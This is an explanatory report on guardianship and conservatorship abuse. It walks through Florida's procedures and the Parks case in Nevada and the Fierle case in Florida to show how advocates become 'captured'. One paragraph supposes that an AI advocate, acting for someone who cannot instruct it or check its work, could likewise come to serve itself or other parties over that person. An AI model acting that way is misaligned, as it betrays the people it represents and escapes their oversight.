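# Guardianship and conservatorship abuse as evidence on how advocates are captured

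## What is a guardian, and what does it mean for one to be captured?

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which a court takes decision-making power from a person it has found unable to make decisions, the ward, and gives it to another person, the guardian. Several US states now use "protected person" instead of "ward". State law governs guardianship, so the terms vary by state. According to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*, a guardian often decides about care and health while a conservator manages the money. Florida uses "guardian" for both roles.

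Courts appoint guardians to protect people at risk, sometimes from relatives or acquaintances who are already exploiting them. Some guardians then exploit their wards. Nobody knows how many do, since even the total number of US guardianships is uncertain. The usual figure of 1.3 million is an estimate based on a handful of states, according to the advocacy group Justice in Aging. Child welfare agencies and court-appointed advocates for children are in a similar position to guardians because they also act for people who cannot direct or dismiss them.

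### From petition to guardian

Florida is a good example because its statutes set out nearly every step and deadline. Under the Florida Statutes' *Petition to determine incapacity* (2026), any adult can start the process by petitioning the court to declare someone incapacitated, which means unable to manage at least some property or meet at least some essential health and safety needs. The petitioner doesn't have to be a relative, and could be a neighbour or a hospital social worker. The petitioner swears to the facts and lists the rights they believe the person can no longer exercise.

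The Florida Statutes' *Procedures to determine incapacity* (2024) then requires that someone read the petition to the person it concerns and that the next of kin named in it receive copies. The court appoints a lawyer for the person in every case, though she may bring in her own. This is a client-directed lawyer, who argues for what the client wants even if the lawyer thinks something else would be better for her. The lawyer cannot become her guardian or work for the guardian or the petitioner.

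Within five days of the petition, the court also appoints an examining committee of three. One member must be a physician or psychiatrist; the others may be nurses, psychologists, social workers or people with similar expertise. The members must have no ties to each other, to the petitioner or to the person. The family doctor normally does not serve, but the members must consult that doctor if available. Each member examines the person separately and has 15 days from appointment to file a report on her physical health, mental health and how well she manages everyday tasks. If two of the three find no incapacity of any kind, the judge must dismiss the petition.

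Otherwise the judge holds a hearing between 10 and 30 days after the last report. The person can testify, call witnesses and cross-examine, or stay silent. The petitioner's side has to show incapacity by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal "beyond reasonable doubt". Unless the judge finds good cause for delay, these deadlines mean the hearing takes place within about seven weeks of the petition.

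Even after finding a person incapacitated, the judge must ask whether something less restrictive would be enough, such as a trust or a power of attorney that the person signed earlier. If so, the judge may not appoint a guardian. But an interested person can stop the trust or power of attorney from counting as an alternative by filing a sworn statement that it is invalid, with a reasonable factual basis for believing so.

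If no less restrictive arrangement would be enough, the judge appoints a guardian and issues letters of guardianship, the document that proves the guardian's authority to banks, doctors and others. The committee and the appointed lawyer are paid from the ward's property, or by the state if she has none. If the judge dismisses the petition, the state court system pays the committee, so its members are paid whatever they report.

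From then on, the court monitors the case mostly through written reports. The guardian has 60 days to file the first, with an inventory of the property, a plan for the ward's care, or both, depending on the guardian's powers. *Duty to file annual guardianship report* in the Florida Statutes (2026) divides the yearly reports that follow into a care plan for the coming year and an accounting of the ward's money for the past one. The guardian must also declare every payment or benefit received from any source for services to the ward. Anyone with an interest in the case, including the ward, has 30 days to object in writing. Once the judge approves a report, it gives the guardian authority to act for the next year.

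### What the ward loses

Florida law sorts the rights at stake by whether someone else can exercise them for the ward. The table is based on the Florida Statutes' *Rights of persons determined incapacitated* (2023).

| Rights a judge can remove but not hand over | Rights a judge can remove and give to the guardian |
| --- | --- |
| To marry | To make contracts |
| To vote | To sue and to defend lawsuits |
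| To apply in person for government benefits | To apply for government benefits |
| To hold a driver's license | To manage property and make gifts |
| To travel | To decide where the ward lives |
| To seek or keep a job | To make health care decisions |
| | To make decisions about the ward's social life |

A limited guardian receives only some of the powers in the right-hand column, because the judge has found that the ward can still do some things for herself. A plenary guardian receives all of them but still needs specific permission from the court for certain acts, including starting a divorce, consenting to sterilization and enrolling the ward in a medical experiment. Whatever the order contains, every ward keeps the right to a lawyer, visitors, privacy, a yearly review, and the return of her other rights as early as possible.

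In 1987 Congressman Claude Pepper said that, apart from the death penalty, guardianship was "the most punitive civil penalty that can be levied against an American citizen". *Persons Disqualified from Being Appointed as a Guardian* (2026), a Florida House of Representatives staff analysis of a bill, still quotes him. Guardianship is not meant as a penalty, but Pepper had a point about how much it takes away. He added that a typical ward has fewer rights than a typical convicted felon.

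Once the guardian takes over, the standard for decisions changes too. Suppose a woman who keeps falling wants to stay in her own house. Her lawyer at the hearing has to argue for that. A guardian who follows the best interests standard asks what would be good for her, and may conclude that she belongs in a care home. Under the other common standard, substituted judgment, the guardian asks what she would have chosen if she were still capable. Florida mixes the two. A guardian may not act against the ward's best interests, and under the Florida Statutes' *Powers and duties of guardian* (2026) has to "consider" the wishes she expresses. The ward also has a right to have her preference about where she lives honored so far as it is reasonable, though in practice the guardian is the first to decide what is reasonable.

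### Who serves

OPPAGA's *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025), a report from the state legislature's research office, distinguishes family, professional and public guardians. Family guardians are relatives or friends of the ward. A professional guardian in Florida is anyone who has ever served three or more wards, except people who serve only their own relatives. Professionals must register with the state, take a 40-hour course, pass an exam and a background check, and post a bond of at least $50,000. They usually draw their fees from the ward's own assets. Public guardians serve people with little or no money who have no suitable friend or relative. Florida contracts with 16 offices to cover its 67 counties.

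Children come under someone else's control through a different process. A child welfare agency investigates a report of abuse or neglect and, if it thinks the child is unsafe, asks a juvenile or family court for custody. In an emergency, it removes the child first and goes before a judge within days. If the judge grants custody, the agency decides whether to place the child with a relative, with a foster family or in an institution, and the parents usually get a chance to regain custody.

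The agency is then both the child's custodian and a party to the court case, so somebody else has to speak for the child. Under federal law, states must appoint a guardian ad litem to qualify for certain grants. The guardian ad litem tells the judge what would be best for the child in that one case, and may be a lawyer or a trained volunteer called a court-appointed special advocate (CASA). Some states also give the child a client-directed lawyer, who argues for what the child wants. The child generally neither chooses nor pays any of these people.

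### Principal, agent and capture

Economists call a person who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the person for whom the agent acts the principal. A homeowner who hires a broker to sell a house is a principal. The broker knows more about the market than she does and would like a quick commission, so their interests diverge a little. The owner has ways of coping: she picked the broker, she can tie the commission to the price, she can ask friends what their houses fetched, and she can hire someone else. (Economists have formal models of how far such tools work.)

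A principal is the person an agent acts for. A ward is a principal who has lost nearly all the usual means of controlling her agent, the guardian. She may not have chosen the guardian, and she cannot set the fee or dismiss the guardian. The law tries to make up for this by making the guardian a fiduciary, who has a legal duty of good faith and may take no private gain from the relationship beyond lawful fees and expenses. It also gives a judge the job of appointing, watching and if necessary removing the guardian on the ward's behalf, but the judge does not see the ward's daily life.

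An advocate is captured when their decisions systematically serve themselves, whoever pays them or some other party instead of the person they represent. Capture need not involve a crime. The term comes from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees.

Mrs. Hale, an invented example, is 84 and has dementia. She has $400,000 in savings and lives in an assisted living home, where the monthly charge already covers help with washing, dressing and medicines. Her professional guardian hires an outside aide for 20 hours a week at $30 an hour. He also bills two hours a week of his own time, at $90 an hour, for coordinating the aide. The aide turns up and the invoices are accurate. Mrs. Hale pays $31,200 a year for the aide and $9,360 for the coordination, together about a tenth of her savings, for help she was already getting. The judge sees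 itemized hours that match the work and approves the fee as reasonable.

A captured guardian makes errors that mostly earn him fees. He may sincerely believe that every visit helps, but he concludes that nearly all his wards need an aide for him to coordinate. Honest errors, across many wards, would sometimes earn him fees and sometimes cost him fees, and he would correct them once he saw the mistake. If he had hired the aide because he misread the home's contract, for example, he would cancel the aide once someone showed him the contract. Theft is easier to detect. If he had withdrawn $40,000 in cash and kept it, a bank statement would show the withdrawal.

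This makes capture hard to prove from one file. An outsider has to compare decisions across many wards, or know what a guardian with nothing to gain would have done. Mrs. Hale's arrangement is lawful in that a court has approved it, but a judge who knew what the home already provided could refuse the fee or find a breach of duty. County clerks told OPPAGA that outside nursing for a ward in assisted living is among the expenses that might trigger a closer look.

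An AI advocate would speak, decide or negotiate for someone who, like Mrs. Hale, cannot instruct it or judge its work. Its designers might study guardianship because courts have long experience with this problem, and their records include cases in which an advocate followed the rules and still failed the person.

### Three conditions that may produce capture

Three features of guardianship are plausible causes of capture: the ward cannot give effective feedback, the court does little checking, and the guardian can profit from decisions against the ward's interests. These can hardly be sufficient causes, since most paid guardianships have all three to some degree and many guardians serve their wards well. The documented cases can show which features matter and how severe they must be to cause capture.

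Feedback is weak in Florida even where the ward has formal rights. Under the Florida Statutes' *Initial guardianship report* (2024), her appointed lawyer must review the guardian's first report and represent her in any objection to it. The lawyer then has no further obligation to her, though most of the guardian's work is still ahead. If the judge has found her totally incapacitated, the guardian does not have to send her the yearly reports or go through them with her. The guardian can also keep family and friends away if he believes that contact may harm her. Even if she manages to complain, a court has already declared her unable to judge her own affairs.

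Guardians must report to the court, but they write the reports themselves. A professional guardian or a member of the guardian's staff must visit each ward every quarter. *Annual appearance of the guardian* (Florida Statutes, 2024) allows the judge to call the guardian in for questions when the yearly report arrives, but does not require it. Under *Judicial review of guardianship reports* (Florida Statutes, 2024), a guardian whose new report is awaiting approval continues under the old one unless the judge orders otherwise. The judge can also send an independent monitor to interview the ward, but does not have to. These rules don't prove that courts neglect their wards, and clerks in all six counties where OPPAGA held interviews reported that they review the required reports in every case. But the quality of supervision depends heavily on how much effort a particular court makes.

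A ward's money pays the people who make decisions for her. The Florida Statutes' *Guardianship* (2024) entitles a guardian to a "reasonable" fee, which a judge assesses using factors that include the hours worked and the size of the ward's estate. If relatives contest the fee, the estate normally pays the cost of the dispute, including the guardian's lawyer, unless the judge finds the fee request "substantially unreasonable". A daughter who challenges a padded bill may therefore reduce her mother's savings by more than the overcharge did. The guardian also has the duty to tell the court that the ward has recovered, even though restoration, the court order that returns the ward's rights, ends the guardian's fees.

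Unpaid guardians can have a financial interest too. A son who expects to inherit his mother's money benefits when he spends less on her care. The same lack of feedback and checking could therefore lead to one ward having an aide she does not need and another going without an aide she needs.

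## How did a professional guardian in Nevada exploit her wards for years?

April Parks, who owned the company A Private Professional Guardian, often had 50 to 100 wards at a time in and around Las Vegas, Nevada. In 2019 a judge sent her to prison for exploitation, theft and perjury. She never stood trial, so no jury tested the evidence, and much of the story rests on accounts from prosecutors, local reporters and her former wards. Her case had all three suspected conditions for capture in an acute form: her wards had almost no way to complain, the family court checked little, and she billed by the hour.

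### Finding a ward and getting the order

A professional guardian needs people who may be incapacitated and have enough money to pay her, and hospitals and rehabilitation centers are obvious places to find them. Herman "Bill" Mesloh, who is blind, said that Parks first visited him in a rehabilitation center in late 2013, after several operations. He told the court that he then spent six months cut off from his wife against his will, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars* (2019).

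*Private guardian April Parks behind bars in Las Vegas*, a report by the local television station KTNV, described court documents showing that Parks had a contract with Valley Health System. The contract would have given her a steadier supply of wards by making her the first choice when the company's six Las Vegas hospitals referred patients for guardianship. Valley Health declined to comment, and the contract doesn't show that hospital staff knew of any abuse. But a hospital has much more reason to get a guardian quickly than to find out how the guardian treats a patient after he leaves, because a patient who cannot agree to a discharge plan may occupy a bed for weeks.

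Parks then had to show the court that the person needed a guardian. KTNV's *Guardianship crimes occurred in courtroom* reports that some of the medical records she used were phony or altered, and that the court accepted them. A Review-Journal editorial, *Victims of guardianship travesty finally receive justice*, put more of the blame on medical professionals who gave her filings "diagnostic cover". These failures differ because a doctor can refuse to sign a careless certificate but may never learn that someone later altered a letter. Both may have happened, in different cases. A court could have caught either one by having someone independent examine the person, as Florida does with its three-member committee. At Parks's sentencing, prosecutors argued that some of her wards had never needed a guardian.

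### Rudy and Rennie North

Rudy and Rennie North lived in their own house in Sun City Aliante, in the Las Vegas area. Rachel Aviv, who wrote about them in *The New Yorker* in October 2017, said in WNYC Studios' *Elderly People, Stripped of Their Rights* that they were in their mid-seventies, had a few hours of help each day and were managing fine. Their daughter, Julie Belshe, lived ten miles away.

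Over Labor Day weekend in 2013, Parks and several colleagues came to the Norths' door. She told the couple that she had a court order and was moving them to an assisted living facility. The family court had already appointed her their guardian, and neither the Norths nor their daughter had known about the request. "We were taken without announcement, without the ability to make a phone call," Rudy North later told the Las Vegas Review-Journal (*Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges*).

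Emergency orders without notice have a legitimate use. If a nephew is emptying his aunt's bank account, a warning gives him time to finish. The person who loses her rights this way depends on a later hearing, where she can answer the claims against her before the order becomes permanent. According to the editorial, the Norths never had a lawyer, though their daughter "vehemently" tried to contest the guardianship. They became permanent wards within about a month, and by then they were already living in a facility in Boulder City under Parks's control. A court would have been much more willing to leave them there, in care with a professional in charge, than to create that arrangement itself.

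In the same month, Parks sold or disposed of most of their belongings, including family heirlooms. A guardian is supposed to "marshal" a ward's assets, which means finding them and bringing them under her control, and she may have to sell some to pay for care. When KTNV interviewed Parks in early 2015, she defended herself by saying that the court instructed guardians to marshal the assets and that they did so for safekeeping. Selling the contents of a house also makes a removal hard to undo, because a couple who win their case return to a home with little left in it.

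The Norths spent two years under Parks's guardianship before Belshe got them out through the courts, and they have lived with her since. Prosecutors accused Parks of stealing $1,300 from the couple through overbilling. Rudy North told the Associated Press (2018) that the guardianship had cost him more than $1 million in assets. That is his own figure, and it may include spending a court would allow, such as the facility's charges. The prosecutors' figure is so much smaller because it covers only the alleged overbilling. They could charge Parks for billing work that nobody needed, but it is much harder to charge a guardian for moving people out of their home and selling their property when a court has given her the power to do it. The editorial described what happened to the Norths as "all legal".

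Parks knew they had not wanted to go. If somebody tried to put her in a guardianship at that age, she told KTNV, "I'm probably going to come out kicking and screaming too". She seems to have thought their resistance was natural and no reason to reconsider.

### Billing

Once Parks controlled a ward's money, she could create work and charge for it. The best known example is what prosecutors called the Christmas gift scheme. Parks bought small presents the wards had not asked for, such as popcorn and socks, and her staff delivered them to the wards' facilities. In KTNV's *The guardian is guilty*, a prosecutor explained that each ward paid more than $100 an hour for the delivery. If Parks had 75 wards and charged each of them for one hour, one round of deliveries would have brought in over $7,500.

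Parks also charged wards for avoidable trips. Staff took deposits to the bank in person when they could have set up direct deposit, and Parks's husband drove to the courthouse and stood in line to file papers he could have submitted online. In 2015, Parks admitted to KTNV that she had made major mistakes with clients' money, including charging one elderly woman $108 for a pair of stretch pants.

The sums per person were mostly modest. Prosecutors alleged that Parks and her office manager stole about $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016, an average of roughly $3,700 each. They alleged that $1,300 of this came from the Norths, or about $54 per month of the guardianship. As with Mrs. Hale's aide, each bill could look reasonable on its own. A reviewer would have to compare dozens of files to see that ward after ward had paid for a Christmas delivery.

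The grand jury alleged that some of the filings were false, not just padded. Of the 212 counts against Parks, 74 were for offering false documents for filing and 58 were for perjury. Those 132 counts, 62 percent of the total, were about what she told public authorities.

### Why nobody stopped her

Jon Norheim, who heard cases on behalf of the judges as the county's guardianship commissioner for a decade, was in the best position to do so. District Judge Charles Hoskin handled appeals from guardianship court. The Review-Journal's editorial writers accused members of the judiciary of having "rubber-stamped her every move", though they also wrote that the people in power who failed the victims had committed no crimes. The paper's reporters blamed an overburdened system with too little oversight.

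Familiarity may also have helped Parks. She had up to 100 wards and appeared in that court regularly, while each ward's family came as strangers, upset and often without a lawyer. A busy official could easily come to trust the calm professional he had dealt with many times. Nobody has shown that Norheim thought this way, but it would explain why even determined relatives got nowhere.

Belshe was about as determined as a relative can be, and she still needed two years. Other families had less chance because they had lost contact with the ward. Barbara Ann Neely, another ward, told the sentencing judge that Parks separated her from her family and friends and that she had felt "buried alive". A guardian who controls visits can keep away the people most likely to notice a problem.

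The Las Vegas Review-Journal explained that police in Nevada rarely investigated guardianship abuse because they saw it as a matter for the courts or for a civil suit. But the courts were approving what Parks did, and a family who went to the police could end up back in front of the same commissioner.

Noel Palmer Simpson, one of the lawyers Parks used in these cases, represented Parks as guardian and later became her co-defendant. If a ward had no lawyer of her own, nobody in court had the job of telling the judge that she wanted to go home.

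### From a seniors' monthly to a grand jury

Journalists reported the abuse before the authorities acted. Reporting in *The Vegas Voice*, a local monthly for seniors, prompted the Review-Journal to investigate, and KTNV broadcast the Norths' story in February 2015. Officials set up an enforcement task force in late March, and the Review-Journal published its own series in April. Investigators began investigating Parks a couple of months after the task force started work. In July, the Nevada Supreme Court created a 25-member commission to study guardianship abuse. Norheim lost his adult guardianship cases the same year and moved to child neglect cases.

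The publicity didn't stop Parks immediately. The acts in the indictment continue until July 2016, well over a year after the first broadcast. The Nevada secretary of state revoked her business license on May 31, 2016, according to the Boulder City Review. She left the state that year and abandoned dozens of wards, leaving the county's public guardian to take them on. A judge issued a warrant for her arrest after she twice failed to appear in one of those cases.

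### Charges, pleas and sentences

A Clark County grand jury indicted Parks and three others on March 8, 2017. The indictment had 270 counts, many of which named more than one defendant.

| Defendant | Role | Counts, March 2017 | Pleas in both cases, November 2018 | Sentence, January 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April Parks | Owner | 212 | Exploitation (3), theft (2), perjury (1) | 16 to 40 years |
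| Mark Simmons | Office manager and business partner | 134 | Exploitation (2), theft (1), perjury (1) | 7 to 18 years |
| Gary Neal Taylor | Parks's husband | 7 | Exploitation (1) | 2 to 5 years |
| Noel Palmer Simpson | Lawyer | 2 | Exploitation (1) | Postponed; the plea deal recommended probation |

The second case began on February 14, 2018, when the Nevada Attorney General announced that a grand jury had that day returned a 17-count indictment against Parks, Simmons, Simpson and James Melton, a Las Vegas police lieutenant. Prosecutors alleged that the four had exploited a married couple, Jerome and Beverley Flaherty, and their estate for $708,171. Both Flahertys died in 2011, and the charges include filing papers in August 2011 that implied Beverley was still alive. The Las Vegas Sun reported that Melton had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial when Parks went to prison.

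Parks entered her pleas on November 5, 2018. Five of the six counts were in the main case, and the sixth, for exploitation, was in the Flaherty case. News outlets described the pleas differently. KTNV reported that she pleaded guilty, while the Associated Press called the plea "an equivalent of no contest" but also wrote that she had admitted to systematic theft. The Nevada Court of Appeals' *Order Affirming in Part, Reversing in Part and Remanding* (2022) identifies it as an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts a conviction but concedes only that prosecutors could prove their case. According to Parks's own sentencing memorandum, "technically she never even admitted" the specific crimes.

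Parks has convictions on six counts, and the rest of the 212 remain allegations. Sources disagree about Simpson's plea. The Associated Press reported that she cooperated with prosecutors and pleaded guilty, while the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian pleads guilty to exploitation, theft charges* (2018) says she entered an Alford plea like the others.

Parks turned down a plea offer that fixed her sentence at 8 to 20 years and took one that let each side argue for any legal sentence. Her lawyer hoped to persuade the judge that others had done much of the wrongdoing and that she had not acted to enrich herself. A presentence report recommended that she become eligible for parole after five years and four months. On January 4, 2019, Judge Tierra Jones sentenced her to 16 to 40 years.

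At that hearing Parks accepted responsibility but said she "never intended harm". She told the judge that she had a passion for guardianship and that in her group practice "some things got ahead of us". Karen Kelly, the county's public guardian, thought Parks had acted out of greed and had fully understood her obligations. KTNV's *Disgraced former Nevada guardian sentenced to serve up to 40 years* reported that Jones asked how it was not harm when wards had nothing to eat and held their shoes together with tape. The court also heard about a storage locker that held urns with the ashes of several wards.

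The restitution was $554,397.71, according to the *Order of Affirmance* on FindLaw; press accounts give "almost $560,000" or "more than $550,000". The plea agreement made this amount cover both cases. Prosecutors had originally alleged losses of about $559,000 in the first case and $708,171 in the second, so the restitution was less than half the combined amount.

Parks has since challenged her conviction. In March 2022 the Nevada Court of Appeals rejected nearly all her complaints about her lawyer but found that he should have filed an appeal for her after the sentencing. In the late appeal that followed, she disputed the restitution and lost. She has been in custody since her arrest in March 2017. If all that time counts towards her sentence and she receives no other credits, the 16-year minimum runs until 2033.

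### What Nevada changed

In the autumn of 2016 the state Supreme Court's commission recommended that every ward have the right to a lawyer, and the legislature adopted that right in 2017. It addresses the most obvious gap in the Norths' case, because a lawyer for the couple could have questioned the medical evidence, opposed the permanent order and asked the court to delay the sale of their belongings.

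A lawyer would have done less about the billing unless she stayed on the case and read the accountings. Florida doesn't require its appointed lawyers to do this after the guardian's first report. Other changes in Nevada targeted this problem more directly. Clark County's court moved guardianship cases from a hearing master to judges, automated its daily compliance reports, opened a hotline and hired an investigator and a compliance officer. In 2018 the courts' new Guardianship Compliance Office hired an investigator and a forensic financial specialist, who is trained to trace money through accounts. A specialist who can see many of one guardian's files together might spot something like the Christmas gift scheme.

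There is little evidence that these reforms work. Law enforcement seems to take guardianship abuse more seriously. The attorney general's office gained a ten-person unit for such crimes, and its 2018 press releases include a guardianship abuse prosecution in Carson City and a prison sentence of up to eight years in a northern Nevada case. More prosecutions could mean that the state is catching more of the existing abuse, and they may deter some guardians. But they don't measure how often guardians still overcharge, or how many people like the Norths now keep their homes because a lawyer represented them. The reforms also came at around the time Parks left and Norheim changed jobs, so even a clear fall in complaints in Clark County would be hard to attribute to the new rules alone.

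## How could a Florida guardian refuse resuscitation for people who wanted to live?

Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian in Orlando, decided whether doctors would try to resuscitate her wards. By early July 2019, judges in 13 counties had put about 450 people in her care, according to Spectrum News' *County probe raises questions about Florida guardian* (2019). One ward, Steven Stryker, had died that May in a Tampa hospital after telling the staff that he wanted to live. Fierle could overrule him because Florida required only a doctor's and the guardian's signatures on a do-not-resuscitate order for someone under guardianship.

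### What the order does

A do-not-resuscitate order is a doctor's instruction not to try to revive a patient whose heart or breathing stops. Staff can still give oxygen, control bleeding and treat pain. According to Florida's *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2023), people with these orders are typically dying or in a persistent vegetative state, though healthy people sometimes have one.

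The doctor and the patient normally both sign the form. If the patient is incapacitated, a guardian can sign instead, and in 2019 no judge had to approve. Yet a guardian needed a judge's permission to sell a ward's house or even pay for a grave marker, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2020). Leaving judges out had some justification, because a dying patient may not live until a hearing.

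### Steven Stryker's last nine months

Stryker was a 75-year-old Navy veteran with alcoholism, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. A chronic condition made swallowing difficult, and he needed periodic upper endoscopies to be able to eat solid food. His friend Linda Lanier was his health-care surrogate, the person he had chosen to make medical decisions if he no longer could, according to the Orlando Sentinel's *Man died after Orlando legal guardian filed 'do not resuscitate' order* (2019).

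In August 2018, while Lanier was out of town, the authorities took Stryker into custody under the Baker Act, Florida's law on involuntary psychiatric examination. He ended up in Florida Hospital Orlando (now AdventHealth Orlando). On August 8 the hospital asked a court for an emergency guardian and proposed Fierle. In its petition, the hospital said his daughter's whereabouts were unknown. Spectrum News' *Guardian removed from 100 seniors' care after death* (2019) reported that state investigators later found her contact details on his advance directive in the hospital's files, and through a quick Google search. Judge Janet Thorpe appointed Fierle about a month after the petition.

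Fierle moved Stryker through several assisted living facilities that could not meet his needs, and he kept returning to the hospital. By May 2019 he was at St. Joseph's Hospital in Tampa, with a feeding tube and a do-not-resuscitate order that Fierle had requested. About a week before he died, doctors there tried to get her to drop the order, but she refused.

Kirtikumar Pandya, a psychiatrist who examined Stryker at St. Joseph's, thought Stryker could not make every decision for himself but could decide that he wanted to live. Pandya asked the hospital to rescind the do-not-resuscitate order and hold an ethics consultation. Fierle attended the consultation and insisted on keeping the order. According to the state investigation report, which ABC Action News obtained, the conclusion was that a court-appointed guardian had the authority to decide about life-saving care.

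Stryker also wanted to keep his feeding tube. According to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Guardian Rebecca Fierle-Santoian arrested and charged* (2020), doctors warned Fierle that capping the tube would probably kill him, but she obtained an order to cap it anyway. Staff capped it on May 9.

The same day, his daughter, Kim Stryker, emailed a complaint to the circuit court. She wrote that her father was "quite lucid and extremely upset" and that he vocally opposed the order. The complaint then went to the Office of Public and Professional Guardians, the state regulator.

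On May 13 Stryker choked. The hospital staff did not try to resuscitate him, and the doctor who pronounced him dead recorded the do-not-resuscitate order as the reason. Resuscitation might not have worked. Lanier and Kim Stryker had been asking a court to let them take over the guardianship, and Lanier said Fierle had agreed to give it up. Lanier sent flowers to the hospital with a note telling Stryker the news, and a nurse told her he was dead.

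### Why his objections changed nothing

Parks's wards had trouble reaching anyone who would listen. But Stryker's doctors, a psychiatrist, his daughter and his friend all knew what he wanted, and several of them told Fierle. Weak feedback is therefore only part of the problem in guardianship. A ward can express a clear wish, and professionals can record it, without anyone having to act on it. Florida law required Fierle to consider Stryker's wishes, but she still made the decision.

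It's less clear that the doctors had to go along with her. House staff wrote in 2023 that a patient can revoke a do-not-resuscitate order at any time, even orally. Taken literally, this would have let Stryker cancel his order by saying he wanted to live. Those at the ethics meeting instead asked who had authority over his care, and a court had given that authority to Fierle.

Bioethics Today's *An American Horror Story* blames the doctors, because a guardian can request a do-not-resuscitate order but cannot write one, and only a court can force a hospital to write one. This seems right, and it means that requiring a doctor's signature should have protected Stryker. But a doctor who refused to sign would have had to defy a court-appointed guardian, at some legal risk, just after the ethics meeting had sided with that guardian.

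A Florida court rule also let any interested adult petition for an urgent ruling on medical treatment and required a preliminary hearing within 72 hours, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2020). The hospital could have petitioned when Pandya objected. Kim Stryker could have too, but a formal petition with sworn facts is much harder to write than an email, and she may not have known the rule existed. Anyone who wanted to restore care had to start a case, even though Fierle could withhold it without going to court.

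### Fierle's defence

Fierle told investigators that the order was a matter of "quality of life rather than quantity". She also said that she had discussed life-saving care with Stryker and that he had agreed to the order. She explained that few facilities would take him because he was a registered sex offender, for lewd exhibition. The investigators accepted that this made placement difficult but held that she was still responsible for getting him suitable care.

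Many families and doctors choose quality of life over a longer life for a dying patient, often rightly, but doctors do not generally consider Stryker's condition terminal. He had lived with it for years, and he died a few weeks before a scheduled endoscopy. The investigators found it unlikely that he had suddenly become unwilling to tolerate the condition once he had a guardian. Pandya, Kim Stryker and Lanier all contradicted Fierle's account of what he wanted.

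Fierle also said that she regularly filed such orders for her wards. House staff later wrote that some of these wards had no significant health problems. That suggests a general policy, which is hard to reconcile with asking what each ward would have chosen.

### Removal and prosecution

On July 3, 2019, 55 days after Kim Stryker's complaint, Judge Thorpe moved to remove Fierle from 98 cases in Orange and Osceola counties. She found that Fierle had signed many do-not-resuscitate orders without permission from families or the court, had taken undisclosed payments from hospitals and other facilities, and had failed to disclose related interests and employees. She also found that Fierle's use of substituted judgment violated professional standards. Thorpe removed her at a closed hearing on July 11 and revoked the do-not-resuscitate orders. Fierle resigned from her remaining cases across the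 state later that month.

The 98 cases in WKMG's *Florida judge revokes 'do not resuscitate' orders in 98 cases* (2019) are the guardianships the revocation covered. Fewer people may have had an order, and the state's investigators could not say how many did. Fierle had never needed the court's permission for these orders, and guardianship files didn't normally contain them.

The investigators worked for the Okaloosa County clerk of court on behalf of the state regulator. They concluded that withholding care had directly caused Stryker's death, and they cited the aggravated manslaughter statute. In February 2020, prosecutors instead charged Fierle with aggravated abuse and neglect of an elderly person.

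Fierle's trial in September 2022 ended in a mistrial because the jury deadlocked, WTSP reported. Her lawyers had kept the jurors from hearing about the do-not-resuscitate order, according to ABC Action News' *Embattled former professional guardian signs plea deal before trial*. The deadlock is therefore little evidence of whether signing the order was a crime, and no other jury considered the question. In February 2023, shortly before a second trial, she pleaded no contest to neglect, which carried up to five years in prison.

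Judge Sam Ward gave Fierle four years of probation. A defence witness called her one of the best guardians he had worked with, "despite her large caseload". The judge said that what she did was wrong and that she had no business providing services to wards or elderly people, ABC Action News reported. During her probation, she cannot take a job that involves working closely with people who need assistance.

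### What the hospital payments show

At the July 11 hearing, AdventHealth's lawyer disclosed that the hospital had been paying Fierle. Orange County's comptroller, Phil Diamond, then reviewed 6,936 documents that a court had ordered AdventHealth to hand over. He found that Fierle had billed AdventHealth at least $3,956,325 for services to 682 patients between January 2009 and June 2019. The annual total rose from $287,301 in 2014 to $901,346 in 2017, according to Spectrum News' *AdventHealth improperly paid guardian Rebecca Fierle nearly $4M* (2019).

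Some of this work may have been legitimate, because a hospital can pay someone to arrange care for a patient who is not a ward, and only 210 of the 682 patients had ever been in a guardianship case. But Florida required Fierle to report payments for wards and have a judge approve her fees, and she did not report $2,514,715. A later county audit, covered in WKMG's *Audit finds missteps in Orange County Clerk of Courts handling of guardianship* (2021), found $2.5 million in direct payments in 117 of 204 cases, or about $21,000 per case.

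AdventHealth paid Fierle an average of $130 an hour, twice the $65 that local rules allowed. Sometimes the ward paid as well. For services in May 2016, she charged the hospital $2,222.64, and the court then approved $1,192.24 from the ward's assets for the same list of tasks. In another case, she had billed the hospital for a patient for about three years before telling the court that she had no previous association with the patient.

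AdventHealth said it was "surprised and dismayed" and that Fierle had billed it improperly. It may well have been a victim of the double billing. But it had asked judges to appoint a guardian it was paying. Phillip Wallace, the outside lawyer who filed those petitions, also represented Fierle in other guardianship cases. AdventHealth told Spectrum News it saw no conflict of interest in this. An elder law attorney quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth's hiring of guardian called conflict of interest* said of the payment arrangement, "I've never seen that". The hospital has since announced it will no longer pay any guardian.

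The payments gave Fierle a reason to please the hospital, which could send her more patients and presumably wanted those who no longer needed treatment to leave quickly. A guardian with that incentive might accept an unsuitable placement, or avoid asking whether a patient needed a guardian. According to Spectrum News' *Guardian Rebecca Fierle new investigative reports* (2019), a complaint from Seminole County described a more direct conflict of interest, in which Fierle received over $99,000 from an assisted living facility and did not report that either. Guardians choose where their wards live, so a facility that pays one may be doing so to get residents.

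The money doesn't explain the do-not-resuscitate orders nearly as well. The comptroller's findings on billing and disclosure don't link any payment to an order. Stryker died in a hospital that belonged to a different company, so his death freed no bed at AdventHealth. A guardian who bills by the hour also stops earning from a ward who dies. Fierle did have about 450 wards, and Stryker must have taken up a lot of her time because few facilities would accept him. That could have influenced her, but nobody has shown that it did. She may simply have put her own view of a life worth living ahead of his. An advocate with nothing to gain could do the same if she were too sure of her own judgment, so the orders are weaker evidence of capture than the undisclosed payments.

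### Florida's rule today

From July 2020, Florida required every guardian to get a judge's approval before signing a do-not-resuscitate order. The same law barred most professional guardians from petitioning for their own appointment, which Fierle had often done.

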